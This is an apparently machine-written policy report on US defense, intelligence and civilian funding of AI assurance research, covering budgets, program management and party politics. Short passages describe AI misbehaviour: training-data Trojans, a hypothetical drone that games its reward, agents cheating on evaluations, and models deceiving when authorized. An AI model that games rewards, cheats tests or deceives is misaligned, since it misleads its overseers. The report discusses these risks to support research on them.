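# Defense and intelligence research agencies as steady funders of AI assurance

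## The agencies, their budgets and what AI assurance means

AI assurance means producing evidence to justify confidence that an AI system will behave as required in a stated use. Several US government agencies fund research on it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), in the Department of Defense, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which serves the intelligence agencies, exist to sponsor risky research. The Pentagon's AI office, its operational testing office and the armed services' laboratories fund or carry out related work. The nearest civilian counterparts are the National Science Foundation (NSF), which gives grants mostly to universities, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and writes technical standards.

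Some people who want assurance research to continue for decades argue that defense and intelligence agencies are a safer source of funding, because both parties vote for national-security budgets. How far this is true depends partly on how these agencies spend their money and what they are buying.

### What the terms mean

A surveillance drone's camera might feed an image classifier, a neural network that gives each object below a label such as "truck", "tank" or "ambulance". To check whether the labels are right, a test team gathers pictures that weren't in the network's training data, has people label them, and counts how often the network's labels match theirs. This is part of test and evaluation, the formal measurement of a system's performance and limits before and during use. A classifier might label 95 out of 100 vehicles correctly at noon but only 60 at dusk, and the drone's operator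 needs to know both figures.

Robustness means keeping correct behavior when inputs change, as when dust settles on the lens, or when an adversary interferes. An adversary could paint a pattern on truck roofs that makes the network more likely to classify them as ambulances. An adversary could also tamper with the training pictures months earlier to plant a Trojan (also called a backdoor), which is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An ordinary accuracy test will probably miss a Trojan because the test pictures don't contain the trigger. Attackers who adapt their methods are even harder to test for. According to NIST (2026), security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand such attackers, so NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced AI models, built a system that searches for increasingly strong attacks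 and measures how much effort a successful one takes.

Assurance covers both accuracy and robustness, and requires evidence of both. The drone's buyer would want the test results, a record of the attacks that testers tried, an account of where the training pictures came from, and a statement of the conditions under which all of this holds. Good evidence can also show that the drone should not be flown. The phrase "in a stated use" matters because evidence gathered above desert roads in daylight gives little confidence about a city at night, even if the classifier happens to work well there.

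Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals it ought to pursue, including when it is more capable than its overseers. A classifier on its own hardly has goals, but suppose the drone also picks its own route and its designers trained it with a reward for every military vehicle it reports. It might earn the most reward by circling one parked column and reporting the same tanks repeatedly, with every label correct. The drone would pass tests of accuracy and tampering, because those tests check the labels, not the reward. No test of the classifier can settle whether the mission itself is a good one.

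The drone example is of little use for systems more capable than their overseers. An analyst can look at the same picture and check whether the object is a truck, and test and evaluation generally needs someone who can make that check. With a more capable system, there may be nobody who knows the right answer. The system may also find ways to pass a test without doing the task. CAISI has published research on AI agents that cheat on standardized evaluations to score higher.

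### The funders

The Department of Defense set up DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet Union's Sputnik satellite. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), the agency has a little over 200 government employees, about 100 of them program managers, and no laboratories, so it hires others to do the research. In fiscal 2020, companies did 62 percent of the work by value and universities 18 percent. The department deliberately kept DARPA separate from the research arms of the Army, Navy and Air Force, so it can fund work that no service has formally requested. That freedom is useful for a subject like assurance, where researchers may see the need well before a service writes it into a requirement.

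IARPA is younger than DARPA and modeled on it. It has been part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, since 2007. According to IARPA's *Our Mission*, the idea arose because those agencies wanted the kind of edge that DARPA had long given the military. IARPA does not deploy technology itself, and its *About Us* says it passes results to the intelligence agencies to put into operation.

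Unlike the research agencies, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) has the main job of getting AI into use. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon formed it in late 2021 by merging several organizations. The office oversees the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for battlefield awareness and command, as well as GenAI.mil, a hub for generative AI.

In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had the office of the Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO), which spreads AI through the forces, report to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. His memo presented the move as a way to drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). DARPA, which sponsors research on whether AI can be relied on, already reported to the same under secretary. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*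 describes a later reorganization that grouped both with several other units in what the department calls one "innovation ecosystem".

Since September 2025 the Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and in November the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Its programs and solicitations continue as before, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, and the order does not change existing regulations, contracts or grants. The office has become less transparent, though. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that its new website lists only two officials, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm to her who runs Maven.

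The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees trials of weapons and other equipment under realistic conditions before the Pentagon commits to buying them in quantity. The office mostly evaluates finished systems and sponsors little new science. Congress funds it through a separate account from DARPA's and the services', and the Pentagon cut its staff sharply in 2025. The service laboratories, such as the Army Research Laboratory, the Naval Research Laboratory and the Air Force Research Laboratory, employ scientists directly, and the services also fund university research from their own accounts.

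NSF and NIST are natural but imperfect comparisons. NSF supports nearly every field of science and has no military customer. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, and its AI work is closer to test and evaluation than to grant-making. CAISI runs model evaluations and drafts guidelines for other evaluators, while NIST's Information Technology Laboratory studies how to measure whether an AI system is trustworthy. CAISI also chairs a task force on national-security risks whose members include the Pentagon and the National Security Agency, so the civilian and defense efforts overlap. CAISI is tiny, with a budget of $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent director, and had stopped publishing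 its research.

### How DARPA and IARPA run a program

At both agencies, nearly everything depends on the program manager, usually a scientist or engineer who comes from a university, a company or another part of government and leaves within about five years. A DARPA program manager thinks up a program, persuades the office director and the agency's director to back it, chooses the research teams, and can end a project that isn't working. DARPA managers may consult outside reviewers but don't have to. NSF managers, by contrast, generally inherit existing programs, must submit proposals to peer review by panels of other researchers, and choose mainly by the panels' rankings, as the Congressional Research Service describes.

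DARPA's reliance on individual managers can both help and hurt a young field. One convinced manager can start a program on, for example, proving properties of neural-network controllers, even if a review panel might think the idea premature. But the manager's successor may not care about the subject. DARPA estimates that a quarter of its managers turn over every year and regards this as healthy. Critics say that the agency forgets what it has already tried, and that managers who recruit their own replacements tend to draw on the same circle of researchers.

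A program's manager sets the measures for judging it before it begins. IARPA's *A Day in the Life of a PM* lists writing the test criteria and setting short- and long-term milestones among the manager's duties. Catherine Marsh of IARPA has said that the agency always funds more than one technical approach to a problem. Every six months to a year, independent laboratories measure each approach against the program's metrics, and IARPA drops those that fall short. The research teams may submit their own results, but the separate test team checks them.

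Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said test and evaluation took a fourth of the agency's budget, according to Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017). In Trajectory Magazine's *Quantum Leaps*, he put that spending at about $2.5 million a year for a typical unclassified program, which implies a total program budget of about $10 million a year. He also estimated that about 20 percent of IARPA's programs, and as many as half of its individual research efforts, ended without reaching a solution. These figures are old and are a director's own estimates. Still, an agency that spends a quarter of its budget checking other people's claims already has habits that assurance research needs.

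A current example is IARPA's BENGAL, a program on the weaknesses of large language models. Four universities and IBM do the research, and Los Alamos National Laboratory does the testing. The teams work on false or ungrounded output, on sensitive facts that a user could piece together from harmless ones, and on getting reliable information out of corrupted sources. In the terms used above, this is robustness and assurance work, and the listed topics don't include whether a model has the right goals. IARPA issued the call for proposals in November 2023 and closed it in February 2024. It gives 2026 as the start of the two-year effort, so the presidency changed between the call and the start.

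BENGAL is shorter than most programs. IARPA (2017) gave three to five years as the normal length, and DARPA's programs run about as long. These programs are meant to end. According to DARPA's *Our Research* (2016), the agency had roughly 250 programs under way at any time and moved the resources to other priorities when one finished. The managers also moved on, and might no longer be around to answer questions about the work. ODNI's *Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity* states that IARPA "does not institutionalize programs".

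A steady funder can therefore drop a subject without any political intervention. Assurance research lasts at DARPA or IARPA only if a later manager proposes more of it and the director agrees. This does happen. The Congressional Research Service lists long-term support for some areas of technology among the reasons outside experts give for DARPA's success. But each renewal is a separate decision, and the agency's priorities may change. In April 2026 IARPA (2026) announced five AI programs under a faster scheme that brings research closer to immediate mission needs. It described them as ways to extract intelligence from sources such as satellite imagery and online video, so they are more about what AI can do for analysts than about whether analysts can rely on it.

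### How a budget line is made

An agency drafts its own budget. The White House Office of Management and Budget reviews and changes the draft, and the President sends the result to Congress as part of the budget request. Congress then passes two kinds of law. An authorization act sets policy and permits programs, often with a funding amount. An appropriations act provides the legal authority to commit money. The request is therefore a proposal, and the budget Congress enacts determines what the agency gets. If the fiscal year begins on October 1 without an appropriation, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, which keeps most programs at the previous year's level for a time. Otherwise, funding lapses.

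The fiscal 2026 budget went through all of these stages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). The President sent his first outline in May 2025. In July, the House passed a defense appropriations bill and a Senate committee approved a different one. No law was in place by October, so funding lapsed. A continuing resolution then funded most agencies until the end of January, and the defense appropriation became law on February 3, 2026. The request for DOT&E was $318.1 million. The House bill included $348.7 million, the Senate committee's bill $321.1 million, and the final law $336.1 million.

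Congress funds NSF and NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, through the commerce, justice and science bill rather than the defense bill. Lawmakers can therefore treat civilian and defense research quite differently in the same year. The Pentagon also has a small cushion because Congress lets it commit research and testing money over two years.

The Pentagon's budget sorts research by how close it is to use. Basic research (6.1) is meant to produce new knowledge, with no specific product in view. An example might be a mathematical study of why tiny changes to a picture can flip a neural network's answer. Applied research (6.2) has a practical aim, such as a method for spotting doctored aerial images. Advanced technology development (6.3) would test that method on an aircraft. The later codes cover prototypes (6.4), full development of a system (6.5), management costs (6.6) and changes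 to systems already in service (6.7). The first two categories fund most university work. In fiscal 2021, DARPA put 15 percent of its money into basic research, 39 percent into applied research and 44 percent into advanced technology development.

An assurance program is a small item in DARPA's total budget, which can rise even in a year when the program ends. DARPA's total is public, but IARPA's is secret, as are some of its programs. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* leaves the details of intelligence spending to a classified schedule, which goes to the President and the appropriations committees. Nobody else can check from budget documents whether IARPA's funding has been steady.

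## What political resilience means, and the argument for defense funders

Political resilience is the degree to which funding for a line of research survives changes of government, party control and political favor. To judge whether defense agencies offer it, one has to say what must survive. An agency can keep its budget and drop a subject. It can also keep the subject and replace everyone who works on it. So it helps to separate four kinds of steadiness:

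- The topline is steady if the funder's total budget stays roughly level or grows.
- The research line is steady if the funder keeps paying for a subject, such as detecting Trojans, even if the program's name changes.
- Individual awards are steady if each research team gets the money it planned on, when it planned on it.
- The question is steady if the money keeps going to the problem that the researchers set out to solve.

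### Two imaginary funders

Suppose two funders each plan to spend $10 million a year for five years on checking whether neural-network controllers for drones behave safely. Funder A's total budget falls by 3 percent a year. It applies the first cut proportionally to this work, then stops funding the work after the second year. Funder B's total budget rises or falls by 10 percent from year to year. It adjusts funding for this work by the same percentage but continues it for all five years.

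| Year | A's topline (year 1 = 100) | A pays for the line ($ million) | B's topline (year 1 = 100) | B pays for the line ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.0 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 97 | 9.7 | 90 | 9 |
| 3 | 94 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 4 | 91 | 0 | 90 | 9 |
| 5 | 89 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Total | | 19.7 | | 48 |

B pays $48 million of the planned $50 million, while A pays about $20 million. Anyone who looked only at total budgets would probably pick A, because its budget declines gradually while B's swings sharply.

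B's researchers may still lose their funding or be moved to other work. Suppose B splits its money equally among four university teams, and after the second year replaces one of them with a fifth team that has a better idea. B's budget line is as steady as before, but the dropped team has received $4.75 million instead of roughly $12 million. Or suppose B keeps all four teams, and in the third year a new program manager asks them to make the controllers fly faster instead of checking that they are safe. B still pays $48 million under the same program name, but only $19 million of it has gone to the original question, slightly less than A spent.

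In Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, Joshua Elliott, a program manager at DARPA from 2017 to 2023, recalls spending $10 million to $12 million over four years on older methods of language processing. When large language models arrived, he kept the same research question but replaced the resulting system with a fine-tuned model, which worked as well or better.

A line of research can also continue after it leaves an agency. *The DARPA Model* describes how DARPA transferred its space programs to NASA soon after its founding, and its DEFENDER missile-defense program to the Army a few years later. About half the agency's staff left when the space programs did, but the agency survived, and government space research continued under another funder.

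### When a program ends on schedule

Defenders of DARPA can fairly answer the complaint that it drops subjects by pointing out that a planned ending is not political volatility. A five-year program that runs its full term, with a new president taking office in the third year, has survived the change of government. Its ending doesn't show whether the next president likes the subject. On the definition above, only losses that politics causes count against political resilience, so Funder A might be perfectly resilient if it always meant to stop after two years, although it then shouldn't have told anyone the funding would last five.

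This is true, but a graduate student whose salary stops is just as badly off if the agency planned it. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) provides some good evidence from medicine on what happens to such people. It studies the main research grant of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which usually lasts four or five years before a laboratory must apply for renewal. Among grants that NIH did renew, it compares laboratories where the new money arrived more than 30 days late with laboratories that had no such gap, using tax and census records to track what happened to the staff.

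In laboratories with a single grant of this type, a gap raised the chance that a staff member was no longer working in the United States by 3 percentage points, an increase of about 40 percent. For graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, the increase was 6.1 points. Faculty members kept their jobs. Of the people the gaps pushed out of US employment, about half seem to have left the country permanently, and most published less. Tham and colleagues found no effect on employment or earnings in laboratories with several such grants.

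It's unclear how far this applies to AI assurance. A DARPA team knows its program's end date years ahead and can look for other work, and AI researchers have well-paid alternatives in industry, which may be bad for assurance research even if it's good for them. But the NIH laboratories did get their money eventually, and a team whose DARPA program has ended may not. The result for laboratories with several grants seems the most useful here. It favors using defense money to supplement civilian grants more than to replace them, since a team with both can probably keep its students when either runs out.

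### The argument and its advocates

The case for relying on defense funders has four premises, and each depends on a different kind of steadiness.

| Premise | Steadiness it needs | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties support national-security budgets. | Topline | Defense totals that fall or swing with party control as much as civilian science budgets do |
| That support reaches the research inside those budgets. | Individual awards, and the basic and applied research accounts behind them | Defense budgets that grow while those accounts shrink or universities lose awards in mid-project |
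| It reaches assurance in particular, because unreliable AI endangers missions. | Research line | Assurance programs that end without successors while spending on military AI grows |
| The resulting work serves AI safety beyond the military. | Question | Programs that drift from reliability toward performance, or results that nobody outside defense can obtain or use |

Most advocates argue for only parts of this, and Judd Rosenblatt comes closest to arguing for the whole. His company, AE Studio, does alignment research and would benefit from more public money for it. In *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, Rosenblatt (2025) observed that policymakers had grown wary of the word "safety", and that Vice President Vance had used a summit in Paris to talk about AI opportunity instead. He proposed presenting alignment as a source of competitive advantage, much as demanding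 military standards had produced better equipment. He wrote that DARPA-style programs had a history of backing risky ideas that other funders ignored. But he would accept any strong federal or philanthropic effort that did the same, so he is arguing more for a style of funding than for Pentagon money.

*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes dividing the work between defense and civilian agencies. DARPA and NSF would lead a joint consortium with companies and universities. DARPA and IARPA would run the riskier programs with national-security uses, and NSF would support more fundamental work through fast grants. For stability, though, Kraprayoon looks to legislation. He writes that an NSF fellowship that Congress authorized by name and funded would be more stable and could survive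 staff turnover. If he is right, writing a program into law may protect assurance research better than placing it in the defense department.

Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, made a case for public funding that doesn't depend on defense. In his 2023 testimony to the House science committee, *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, he argued that companies spend too little on understanding how their models reach decisions because commercial applications pay better. He proposed largely civilian remedies, including computing resources for academics, NSF grants alongside private donors, and public rankings like NIST's for face recognition. Companies' underinvestment is a reason for some government body to fund this work, but the argument for the Pentagon also requires the claim that politicians will treat defense funding more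 favorably.

### Party support and where it goes

On that claim, the record favors defense less than one might expect. *Partisan disparities in the funding of science in the United States* (Furnas, Fishman and colleagues, 2025) examined 171 federal science and research accounts from fiscal 1980 to 2020. Both parties funded defense research, but the Pentagon's science accounts received on average over $1 billion more each under Republican presidents than under Democratic ones. It describes support for NSF in Congress as "mostly bipartisan". Since civilian science has also had some bipartisan support, the argument for defense funders depends on defense research faring better than civilian science when power changes hands.

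Furnas and colleagues warn against reading too much into the size of these differences. Party control changed only a limited number of times in 40 years, and the differences were no longer statistically significant when they added more controls to their main model of all the accounts together. They also caution that past support doesn't guarantee future support, given recent proposals for deep cuts to science agencies. Judging how steady each side has been requires comparing the budgets themselves.

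Rivalry with other countries probably explains some of the appeal of defense research. In a survey of 5,111 American adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that Republicans and Democrats broadly agree on the importance of leading the world in science, even though Republicans have become less confident in scientists. The Washington Times (2021) reported that DARPA was poised to receive billions of dollars it hadn't asked for, through amendments to a Senate bill that had initially proposed $100 billion for NSF. Both parties feared China and worried about foreign access to government-funded research. This supports the idea that politicians direct money to defense when they are anxious, but defense agencies could also lose that money when the anxiety fades, so it is weaker evidence that their funding is steady.

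Even when the defense budget is generous, the agency decides how much of it reaches laboratories. Elliott told Statecraft that some DARPA directors give each technical office its own budget, while others make all the offices compete for a single pot. An office that prioritizes assurance might therefore do well under one director and badly under the next, even if the total budget stayed the same.

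He also thought the ARPA name might make research easier for Congress to fund. His examples were education and infrastructure, so his argument supports copying DARPA in civilian departments as much as funding DARPA itself. But the name is not enough. The Department of Homeland Security's version, HSARPA, collapsed, and people involved blame the lack of a clear mission. In Elliott's view, DARPA's advantages include a clear mission and a built-in customer "with very deep pockets".

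### Whether missions create a demand for assurance

The third premise depends on the customer, because someone who sends soldiers out with a machine has good reason to care whether it works. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the history. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud missile, and 28 American soldiers died. In 2003 Patriots shot down two allied aircraft. Failures like these led to decades of investment in testing, which worked fairly well for software whose rules engineers could read. Testing works less well for neural networks, whose behavior comes from training.

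CNAS expects the pressure to grow as AI improves. A system that analyzes intelligence is more useful with access to more data, and one that plans operations is more useful with access to command systems. Agencies will hold back that access unless they trust the system, so lack of trust would limit what the military gets from AI more than lack of ability would. AI companies have some reason to work on this problem themselves, but they may put it off because they are competing hard. CNAS therefore asks NSF, DARPA and IARPA to fund the alignment research that companies neglect.

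Others have made similar arguments. The Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) argued that stopping foreign hackers would not be enough to win the race if America's own AI did not pursue America's goals. DARPA (2026) uses the phrase "underfunded and under-explored" to argue for AI Forge, its joint program with NSF and CAISI.

However, a need for reliable AI doesn't guarantee money for research on it, because a commander can decide to accept the risk instead. In its January 2026 AI strategy, which CNAS quotes, the Pentagon says that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". That comes close to denying the need for reliable AI, at least in decisions about deployment. The department could still fund long-term research while fielding imperfect systems now, and may even need the research more because it is in a hurry, but the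 people who set its priorities would have to see it that way.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) raises a different worry, that work may still be called "safety" after its standards have fallen. It argues that AI developers have replaced established safety methods with vague ones to speed up military adoption, and have lowered the thresholds for acceptable risk in doing so. If the same happened to assurance, a budget table would still show a well-funded research line, and one would have to read the test criteria to see that the standard had changed.

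Furnas and colleagues found that each field's share of federal grants stayed roughly the same from 1952 to 2019, whichever party controlled Congress. This doesn't settle the question either, because fields such as "information and computing sciences" are too broad to show a shift from checking AI to speeding it up. The researchers also suggest that peer review may help keep the shares stable, and DARPA's managers don't have to use it.

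### Whether the work helps anyone else

The last premise matters most to people who care about AI safety in general. The best reason to believe it is that some tools have several uses. According to CNAS, many of the methods for detecting a model that an adversary has tampered with also help to detect one that has learned the wrong goal on its own. A military sponsor might pay for research on detecting tampering, and civilians would get some help with detecting wrong goals, provided the researchers can publish. AE Studio goes further, calling winning the AI race and making AI safe "the same problem" in a summary of a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* op-ed on its *Media & writing* page.

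Judging by the detail CNAS gives, assuring military models doesn't seem to be quite the same problem as assuring civilian ones. Developers have often tried to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Military and intelligence work requires withholding information from people without clearance, deceiving opponents and sometimes using force. Methods that suit civilian models may therefore not transfer to military ones, and some military methods probably won't suit civilian models either. For example, an intelligence agency would value a technique for making a model deceive only when authorized, but a hospital would rather have a model that doesn't deceive at all.

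Some critics object to doing this work for the military, even if the technique is good. When AE Studio advertised a DARPA-funded alignment project on an AI safety forum, Mordechai Rorvig replied that such a post didn't belong there. He argued that militaries are the worst actors from the standpoint of misuse, and that AI safety shouldn't adopt the goal of making AI systems obey them. Others answered that the Pentagon will build these systems anyway, and that they'll be worse if alignment researchers stay away. If so, the work could make military AI more reliable, but whether that makes the rest of the world safer depends on how the military uses it.

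Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, recommend that governments and others acting in the public interest specifically support alignment work that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. Both camps could use this as a test. A program to find hidden triggers in widely used models would probably pass. A program to make a targeting system follow orders more exactly might reduce accidents but do nothing about misuse.

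The sponsor's wording gives some idea of what research it will fund. NSF describes the aim of AI Forge as AI that is more reliable, secure in contested environments and "understandable to its operators". Research on that could well help civilian operators too, such as power companies and air-traffic controllers. But it assumes that the operators' own goals are sound, and it may be less useful when a system is too capable for any operator to check.

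## How steady defense research budgets have been compared with civilian science

The argument for defense funders begins with two premises, that both parties support national-security budgets and that this support extends to the research within them. Budget figures can test both. However, civilian science funding was also steady for a long time. Evans (2025), who studies science policy at Rice University, describes federal research funding before 2025 as "remarkably stable" through decades of political change, financial crises and wars. If he is right, steady funding before 2025 doesn't distinguish defense agencies from NSF, and what has happened to their budgets since then matters most.

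### What presidents asked for NSF and what Congress gave

NSF's *Summary Tables* list the request and the appropriation for each year up to fiscal 2025, and the request for 2026. The later figures below come from *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request*, by Harvard's federal relations office, and from McKenzie's *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump* (2026).

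| Fiscal year | Request by | Request ($ million) | Enacted ($ million) | Enacted against request | Enacted against previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Obama | 7,767 | 7,033 | −9.4% | +3.3% |
| 2013 | Obama | 7,373 | 6,884 | −6.6% | −2.1% |
| 2014 | Obama | 7,626 | 7,172 | −6.0% | +4.2% |
| 2015 | Obama | 7,255 | 7,344 | +1.2% | +2.4% |
| 2016 | Obama | 7,724 | 7,463 | −3.4% | +1.6% |
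| 2017 | Obama | 7,964 | 7,472 | −6.2% | +0.1% |
| 2018 | Trump | 6,653 | 7,767 | +16.8% | +3.9% |
| 2019 | Trump | 7,472 | 8,075 | +8.1% | +4.0% |
| 2020 | Trump | 7,066 | 8,354 | +18.2% | +3.5% |
| 2021 | Trump | 7,741 | 9,087 | +17.4% | +8.8% |
| 2022 | Biden | 10,169 | 8,863 | −12.8% | −2.5% |
| 2023 | Biden | 10,492 | 9,877 | −5.9% | +11.4% |
| 2024 | Biden | 11,355 | 9,060 | −20.2% | −8.3% |
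| 2025 | Biden | 10,183 | 9,060 | −11.0% | 0.0% |
| 2026 | Trump | 3,903 | 8,750 | +124% | −3.4% |
| 2027 | Trump | 3,963 | 7,000 (House subcommittee only) | +77% | −20% |

White House budget requests for the National Science Foundation change with the president's party, but the amounts Congress enacts mostly don't. From 2018 to 2026, requests ranged from $3.9 billion to $11.4 billion, while enacted budgets stayed between $7.8 billion and $9.9 billion. Congress always gave the agency more than Trump requested and less than Biden requested.

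From 2007 to 2026, leaving out a $3 billion stimulus in 2009, NSF's enacted budget changed by an average of about 4 percent a year, up or down, and fell five times. The largest fall, in 2024, was partly due to $1.04 billion that Congress had added the year before through a disaster-relief bill. Without that money, the budget would have risen 2.5 percent in 2024.

Support for civilian science was tested in fiscal 2026, when the President asked for a 57 percent cut to the National Science Foundation and his party controlled both houses of Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), the House committee proposed $7.0 billion and the Senate committee $9.0 billion. Congress settled on $8.75 billion. NIST, which houses CAISI, did even better. *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, from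 the mechanical engineers' society ASME, puts NIST's 2026 request at about $833 million and its appropriation at about $1.85 billion, though McKenzie notes that $386 million of this was for construction. So civilian science also has protectors in both parties.

NSF's position looks weaker in light of two other details. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $17.8 billion for NSF in 2026, about twice what it got. So legislation would make a fellowship more stable, as Kraprayoon hopes, only if Congress also appropriated the money each year. In 2025, Trump also canceled $234 million that Congress had provided as emergency money for NSF's large facilities, because he found that there was no emergency. The table counts this money as enacted, although NSF couldn't spend it.

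### DARPA's longer record and the cuts of 2013

DARPA's budget has also been "relatively steady," according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2021 dollars, it fell 2.4 percent, from $3.59 billion in fiscal 1996 to $3.50 billion in fiscal 2021. Over the same period, basic research grew from 3 percent of the budget to 15 percent, or from roughly $110 million to $525 million, which was good for universities.

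DARPA's budget was steady, but NSF's grew faster. Without adjusting for inflation, DARPA's budget rose by 54 percent in those 25 years, while NSF's rose by 52 percent in just the 15 years to 2021, excluding that year's $600 million of pandemic relief. From 2021 to 2025, DARPA's budget grew by 26 percent to $4.41 billion, while NSF's stayed roughly level.

DARPA's clearest advantage is in the budgets presidents propose for it. In his first full budget, for fiscal 2018, Trump requested $3.17 billion for DARPA, which Gallo, of the Congressional Research Service, calculated as a 9 percent increase. The same budget would have cut NSF by 11 percent. Congress then increased NSF's budget, so the two agencies' results differed less than the requests suggested, but DARPA had no proposed cut for Congress to reverse. On its budget page, DARPA says it could not fulfill its mission without "consistent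 broad support from Congress".

Total Pentagon spending on early research (basic research, applied research and advanced technology development) grew from $2.3 billion in fiscal 1978 to $13.4 billion in fiscal 2018, an increase of nearly 90 percent after inflation. Summarizing a congressional report, the Federation of American Scientists noted that this spending faces little direct opposition but "intense competition" for money. Congress has often added to it. In fiscal 2023 the Pentagon asked for $16.5 billion, and Congress provided $22.4 billion. A low request therefore doesn't always mean the work is in trouble, since the Pentagon may expect Congress to make up the difference.

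Sequestration in 2013 cut both defense and civilian research budgets. The Budget Control Act of 2011, which passed with votes from both parties, imposed automatic cuts across defense and domestic programs after Congress failed to agree on other savings. Lawmakers had included defense to make the cuts painful enough that both sides would bargain. NSF's budget fell by 2.1 percent and passed its 2012 level a year later. The long-run DARPA figures compare 1996 with 2021, so they don't show how far DARPA's budget fell in 2013 or how fast it recovered. The episode is evidence against the idea that national-security budgets are always safe, because Congress was willing to put them at risk when it wanted a bargain on something else.

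### How much party control has mattered

Congress tends to moderate presidents' requests, which fits what Furnas and colleagues found for 1980 to 2020. For each of the 171 science accounts in their study, they collected four figures a year: the President's request, the House committee's bill, the Senate committee's bill and the enacted amount. They estimated how each figure differed when Republicans held the House, the Senate or the presidency, allowing for the size of the federal budget.

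The average account got about $150 million more when Republicans controlled the House and about $100 million more under a Republican president. Control of the Senate made no reliable difference. Furnas and colleagues suggest that this is because most bills need three-fifths of senators to end debate, so the majority party usually needs votes from the other party. The three-fifths rule also seems to be the best explanation of why Congress's final figures are steadier than presidents' requests. It protects NSF's bill as much as the Pentagon's, which counts against the view that defense research is specially protected from politics.

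The study doesn't show that defense research funding depends less on party control than civilian funding does, which would be expected if defense research were unusually resilient. Pentagon science accounts did considerably better under Republican presidents, as did those of NIH. NSF's accounts did somewhat better under a Republican House, but the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Science accounts in the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, did worse under Republican presidents. These results gave researchers who wanted to avoid the effects of elections no reason to choose the Pentagon over NSF. All of the estimates are subject to the warnings about small samples and added controls mentioned earlier.

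The study also shows that little of an appropriation may reach universities. As of 2019, the government had outstanding commitments from these accounts of about $370 billion for grants and similar awards and more than $1.5 trillion for contractors. Furnas and colleagues suggest that Republicans may favor science spending partly because so much of it goes to private firms. If so, some of the support for defense research is support for the companies that do it, and it might continue even if the government stopped funding university researchers.

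An agency's total budget can also be stable while politicians try to cut a program within it. Between 2009 and 2012, prominent House Republicans tried three times to abolish or heavily cut NSF's funding for political science. If they had succeeded, NSF's total budget would hardly have changed, because political science was a tiny part of it.

Furnas and colleagues counted only regular annual appropriations, leaving out emergency money and money from reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate by simple majority. That was reasonable for the years they studied, but the Pentagon's research budget now depends much more on reconciliation.

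### Where the 2026 defense increase came from

In the President's fiscal 2026 budget, the Pentagon was the only one of the five largest research funders to get an increase. Its research and development funding would have risen by $21.0 billion, or 23 percent, to $112.9 billion, but the Congressional Research Service found that this total included $37.1 billion the administration expected from a reconciliation bill. Without that money, the Pentagon's research and development funding would have fallen by $16.1 billion, or 18 percent.

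Republicans passed the bill without Democratic votes, and it became law in July 2025. The increase was therefore a poor example of bipartisan support for defense. It depended on one party holding the House, the Senate and the presidency, so a later Congress under divided control couldn't repeat it in the same way.

The 18 percent figure uses the White House budget office's definition of research and development, which leaves out software programs and upgrades to systems already in service. In the Pentagon's own accounts, which include both, the regular request was only 0.3 percent below the 2025 level. This suggests that the cuts would have fallen mostly on research and new development, though the two sets of figures also differ in other ways. Congress instead raised the Pentagon's regular research and testing budget by 3 percent, to $148.6 billion, so support from both parties kept regular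 funding from falling even without the extra bill.

The reconciliation law added $65.5 billion to defense research and testing in 2026, according to the Department of War's line-by-line research budget, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). Only about 1.3 percent of this went to early research, with $49.5 million for basic research and $781.8 million for applied research. DARPA got $467 million, which raised its budget from 2 percent below its 2025 level to 8.6 percent above it.

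Money that Congress provided for defense research wasn't always spent on research. When funding lapsed in October 2025, Trump directed the Pentagon to pay the troops from unspent 2025 funds, and the Congressional Research Service cites reporting that $8.0 billion of this came from research and testing. The money was still available because research funds can be spent over two years, a rule that also protects research teams when a budget is late.

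### The fiscal 2027 request

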